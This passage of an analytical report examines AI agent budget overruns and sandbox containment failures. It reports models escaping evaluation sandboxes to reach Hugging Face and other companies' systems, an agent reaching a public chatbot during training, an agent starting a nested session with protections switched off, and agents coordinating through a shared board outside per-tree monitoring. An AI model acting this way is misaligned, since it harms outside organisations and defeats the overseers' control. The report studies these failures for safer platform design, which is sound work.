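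The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, reported by a single user. Another user spent $235 on Claude Code in four days. Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight groups by cause:

| Cause | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps retrying a failed step | 27 | 12 |
| Cost or usage figures are missing or wrong | 22 | 9 |
| The context keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 | 5 |
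| The framework has no working budget limit | 12 | 6 |
| An agent delegates to several children | 11 | 6 |
| Software silently drops settings meant for the model provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images or other media inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

The typical fault in the delegation group is the race condition that Khan reproduced with three child agents sharing one balance. The paper at one point calls this the most common failure in the catalogue, but by its own counts retry loops are more than twice as common.

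According to Khan, a spending cap would limit the damage from all eight causes. This is true only if the cap uses correct usage figures, and incorrect or missing figures are the second most common cause in the table.

Projects often fixed these faults quickly, sometimes on the day they were reported. Khan found no case in which anybody had prevented an overrun before at least one user paid for it. This partly reflects the method, because people have no reason to file a bug report when a limit works.

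### How far the counts can be trusted

A second person labelled the entries independently. To compare the two sets of labels, Khan used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random with the same frequencies. The raters labelled the type of case as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%, and would have agreed on about 35% by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.837, which is high.

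Kappa for the cause was only 0.44. The raters agreed well on faulty cost figures (0.78) and fairly well on images and other media (0.65), but the other groups overlap. An agent that keeps starting child agents to retry a failed step could count as a retry loop or as delegation. A different rater could easily have counted 8 or 15 delegation cases instead of 11.

The high score also doesn't confirm the number 63. That number comes from a separate grouping, and 82 of the 110 entries have one of the two bug labels.

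These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend, because nobody knows how many runs the projects had. Users also don't report every overrun, and Khan chose the projects partly because they had reports of overruns.

Khan tried to reduce that last problem by also sampling the 20 most popular agent projects, whether or not they had budget complaints. Twelve had at least one relevant report. A single rater did this work, and a popular project with thousands of bug reports will contain an example of almost any fault. Still, the same main causes appeared in this sample. Khan claims only that separate teams keep making the same mistakes, and the catalogue is good evidence of that.

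### The $47,000 bill

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises an incident at GetOnStack, a company that built four agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first to clarify, and the two repeated this exchange for 11 days. The system had no limit on the number of exchanges, no spending cap and no alert, and nothing appeared to be broken because every message arrived correctly. The total bill was $47,000. GetOnStack then spent six weeks building the missing controls, which took about 3,500 lines of code.

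The weekly costs in the same account don't add up to that total:

$127 + $891 + $6,240 + $18,400 = $25,658

The other $21,342 is unexplained. The length of the loop doesn't explain it either, since 11 days at the average rate of the most expensive week would cost about $28,900. As ZenML warns, the account also promotes a product, because GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such failures.

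Later versions of the story add conflicting details. In *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, RapidFlow Automation names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy and says the team found the bill on a dashboard. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia says they learned of it from the monthly invoice, and traces the story to a Medium post that the site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. A freeCodeCamp tutorial dates the loop itself to that November, but it must have happened earlier if GetOnStack spent six weeks on repairs before telling the story. The tutorial also describes a Claude Code loop that cost "between 16,000 USD and 50,000 USD", whereas an invoice would give a single figure.

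The same sum appears in a different story. According to Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse*, an unnamed financial company found a $47,000 bill on 1 April 2026, after 23 Claude Code child agents had worked on a large codebase for 72 hours. Several details are doubtful:

- The post says the agents ran unattended over the weekend, but 1 April was a Wednesday, so the 72 hours began on Sunday. A heading then dates the events to 1–3 April, after the team had found the bill.
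- It blames children that start children of their own. Claude Code didn't offer this until June, though a child with a shell could have launched a separate session.
- It cites a GitHub discussion as the root of the story. VibeCodeHQ lists that discussion under a title about an abnormal drain on usage limits, which is a different complaint from a large bill.

Anthropic attributed Claude Code's usage drain mainly to tighter limits at peak hours and growing contexts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. It had also fixed some bugs, none of which caused incorrect billing. Septim Labs was taking reservations for a $29 tool that stops child agents from overspending.

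Both sums are possible. The second story works out at about $28 per agent per hour, or 19 calls an hour if each sends 500,000 tokens at $3 per million. But neither ZenML nor Septim Labs reproduces an invoice or cites confirmation from a model provider. It is reasonably certain that GetOnStack told the first story about itself, but the second rests entirely on a vendor's word. The $47,000 figure is therefore unconfirmed, and operators have no good reason to treat it as a typical loss. The weekly figures are more instructive, if they are accurate, because a cap of $500 a week, nearly four times the first week's cost, would have stopped the loop in the second week.

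### What the laboratories disclosed in July and August

The most serious containment failure became public in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the models had reached Hugging Face's internal systems because the one outside connection their sandbox permitted wasn't secure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found, and attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally.

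*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the security team acted only on 4–5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the service they were using. For about five weeks, then, OpenAI lacked a rule requiring somebody to stop the run.

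Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and found three incidents in six of them. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company explains that the test machines should have been offline. A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environment, left them connected to the internet. That one misconfigured boundary was behind all three incidents:

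- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database and several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 reached 15 computers outside the test and then the infrastructure of a security company.
- An internal research model reached another company's application.

Anthropic's report, unlike Khan's catalogue, gives the total number of runs. The models reached outside systems in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This isn't the failure rate of a sandbox, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had the connection open. If only a hundred did, the models reached outside systems in 6% of those.

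The prompt had told all three models that they had no internet access, so they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while the research model stopped. Anthropic suggests that stating clearly which systems were in scope might have prevented the incidents, though blocking internet access would have done so whatever the models believed.

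The earliest intrusion dated from April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

OpenAI also disclosed smaller failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks behaved in ways that tests before its internal release hadn't caught, and that the company paused access to it. In one case, the model used its login to reach other machines in its user's part of the company's computing cluster without a good reason. The login permitted this access.

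eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed an incident too, and Green mentions one involving Google's Gemini. These disclosures confirm that the problem isn't limited to one company. They can't rank the companies, since a laboratory that reviews more of its logs will find more to report.

### What changed, and what failed again

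Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious runs. It promised continuous monitoring of evaluation records and stricter checks on outside vendors, and began discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, says Anthropic also temporarily halted training. The company's statement of 30 July doesn't mention a halt in training.

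In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also paused research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet, though TechSpot reports that some of this work soon resumed under tighter controls. eWeek puts the extra computing needed for the added monitoring during development at 20%.

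On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filter on its network lookups, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety argument for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did flag the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

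OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with other tool use by those models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done further security testing. On 23 October, the company announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

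OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Stopping a large tree of agents that quickly would limit spending as well as damage. OpenClaw's largest default tree has 3,125 agents at the bottom, which together would spend $45,000 an hour at the rates assumed earlier. They would spend about $440 in 35 seconds and $112,500 in two and a half hours.

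The 35 seconds begin when a person or program gives the order, so with September's detection time, the agent would still have had about 15 minutes. Stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop programs the agent has already started, so a platform with a similar switch also needs to end those processes and revoke their credentials.

### Which incidents involved child agents

Most of these incidents had little to do with parents and children:

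| Incident | Agents involved | Child agents |
|---|---|---|
| GetOnStack's bill | Four agents that exchanged messages | None described |
| Septim Labs' story | One main agent and its children | 23, unverified |
| Hugging Face | Many agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems | Role unclear |
| Anthropic's three incidents | A Claude model in each of six runs | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's long-running model | One agent that opened a second coding agent | Yes, in one case |
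| OpenAI's September training run | One agent | None mentioned |

In the clearest case of one agent starting another, the long-running model launched a nested Codex session to use a command-line tool. It launched the session with the protections switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents to test its new monitoring, the monitoring missed this action and others, all of which the company judged to be of low severity.

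The case matters more for platform design than its severity suggests. An agent started from a shell is a child in practice, but the parent's harness records only a command, so its depth limit, list of permitted tools and token budget may not apply to the child. An operating-system sandbox around the parent would still confine the new agent if the command ran inside it. An operator can also block the launch commands of known agents, or limit the sandbox's model credentials to ones that work only through the platform's gateway.

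OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents in different tasks communicated through a shared message board. According to Green, they used it to divide up work. No parent agent had to put them in contact. A trace that links each agent only to its parent would show these agents as unrelated, and a budget for each tree would count their spending separately. Any service that several sandboxes can write to, such as a package store or a cache, could carry messages between agents.

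Child agents may also have played a part. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted an executive who wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking, or whether there had been "some 'value drift' between it and its subagents". An investigator needs the task text each parent wrote and the report each child returned to answer that.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

Green asks whether a sandbox can contain agents that actively look for a way out. He presents his role mainly as weighing other people's arguments against each other.

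One view is that every failure so far had an ordinary explanation and that careful engineers know how to prevent them all. Anthropic's machines were online by mistake. OpenAI's staff had a warning in May and let the run continue, and Green notes that when they rebuilt the affected machine in July, they left a known flaw unpatched. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. On this view, developers should build the sandbox properly, remove the internet connection and respond to alarms.

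The opposing argument is that capable agents find flaws faster than people can remove them. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that kernel flaws prevent containers from containing, and that agents have become surprisingly good at combining several small flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own defences. Among the flaws they found were escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is better that OpenAI's own tests found these flaws than that a model in training did, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents escape only through carelessness.

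Scale makes the problem worse. If each run has one chance in 100,000 of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in 141,006 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^141,006 = 76%

A second barrier that independently stopped 90% of escapes would reduce this to 13%. But the barriers may not be independent, because agents that share what they learn, as those at OpenAI did, can work on the first barrier over many runs and then start on the second together.

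Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly "prosaic", something that better security can fix, when the deeper trouble is that its models behave this way at all. OpenAI's own conclusion that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks supports part of this argument. A sandbox limits what such a model can reach but doesn't change what the model will try once it has legitimate access.

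Anthropic's incidents provide little evidence about whether a well-built sandbox holds, because the connection was open and the models had no barrier to break. The Hugging Face and September incidents are stronger evidence against relying on a sandbox alone, since in both cases an agent got past a barrier OpenAI had built. The September failure also came after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Designs such as Airlock, which moves the enforcing software out of the agent's reach, address some of these weaknesses.

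How much a sandbox can block depends largely on what the agent is for. A laboratory can train a model on a stored copy of the web and remove its internet connection, but the web shop's sandbox has to leave some connections open because its agent answers customers and orders from suppliers.
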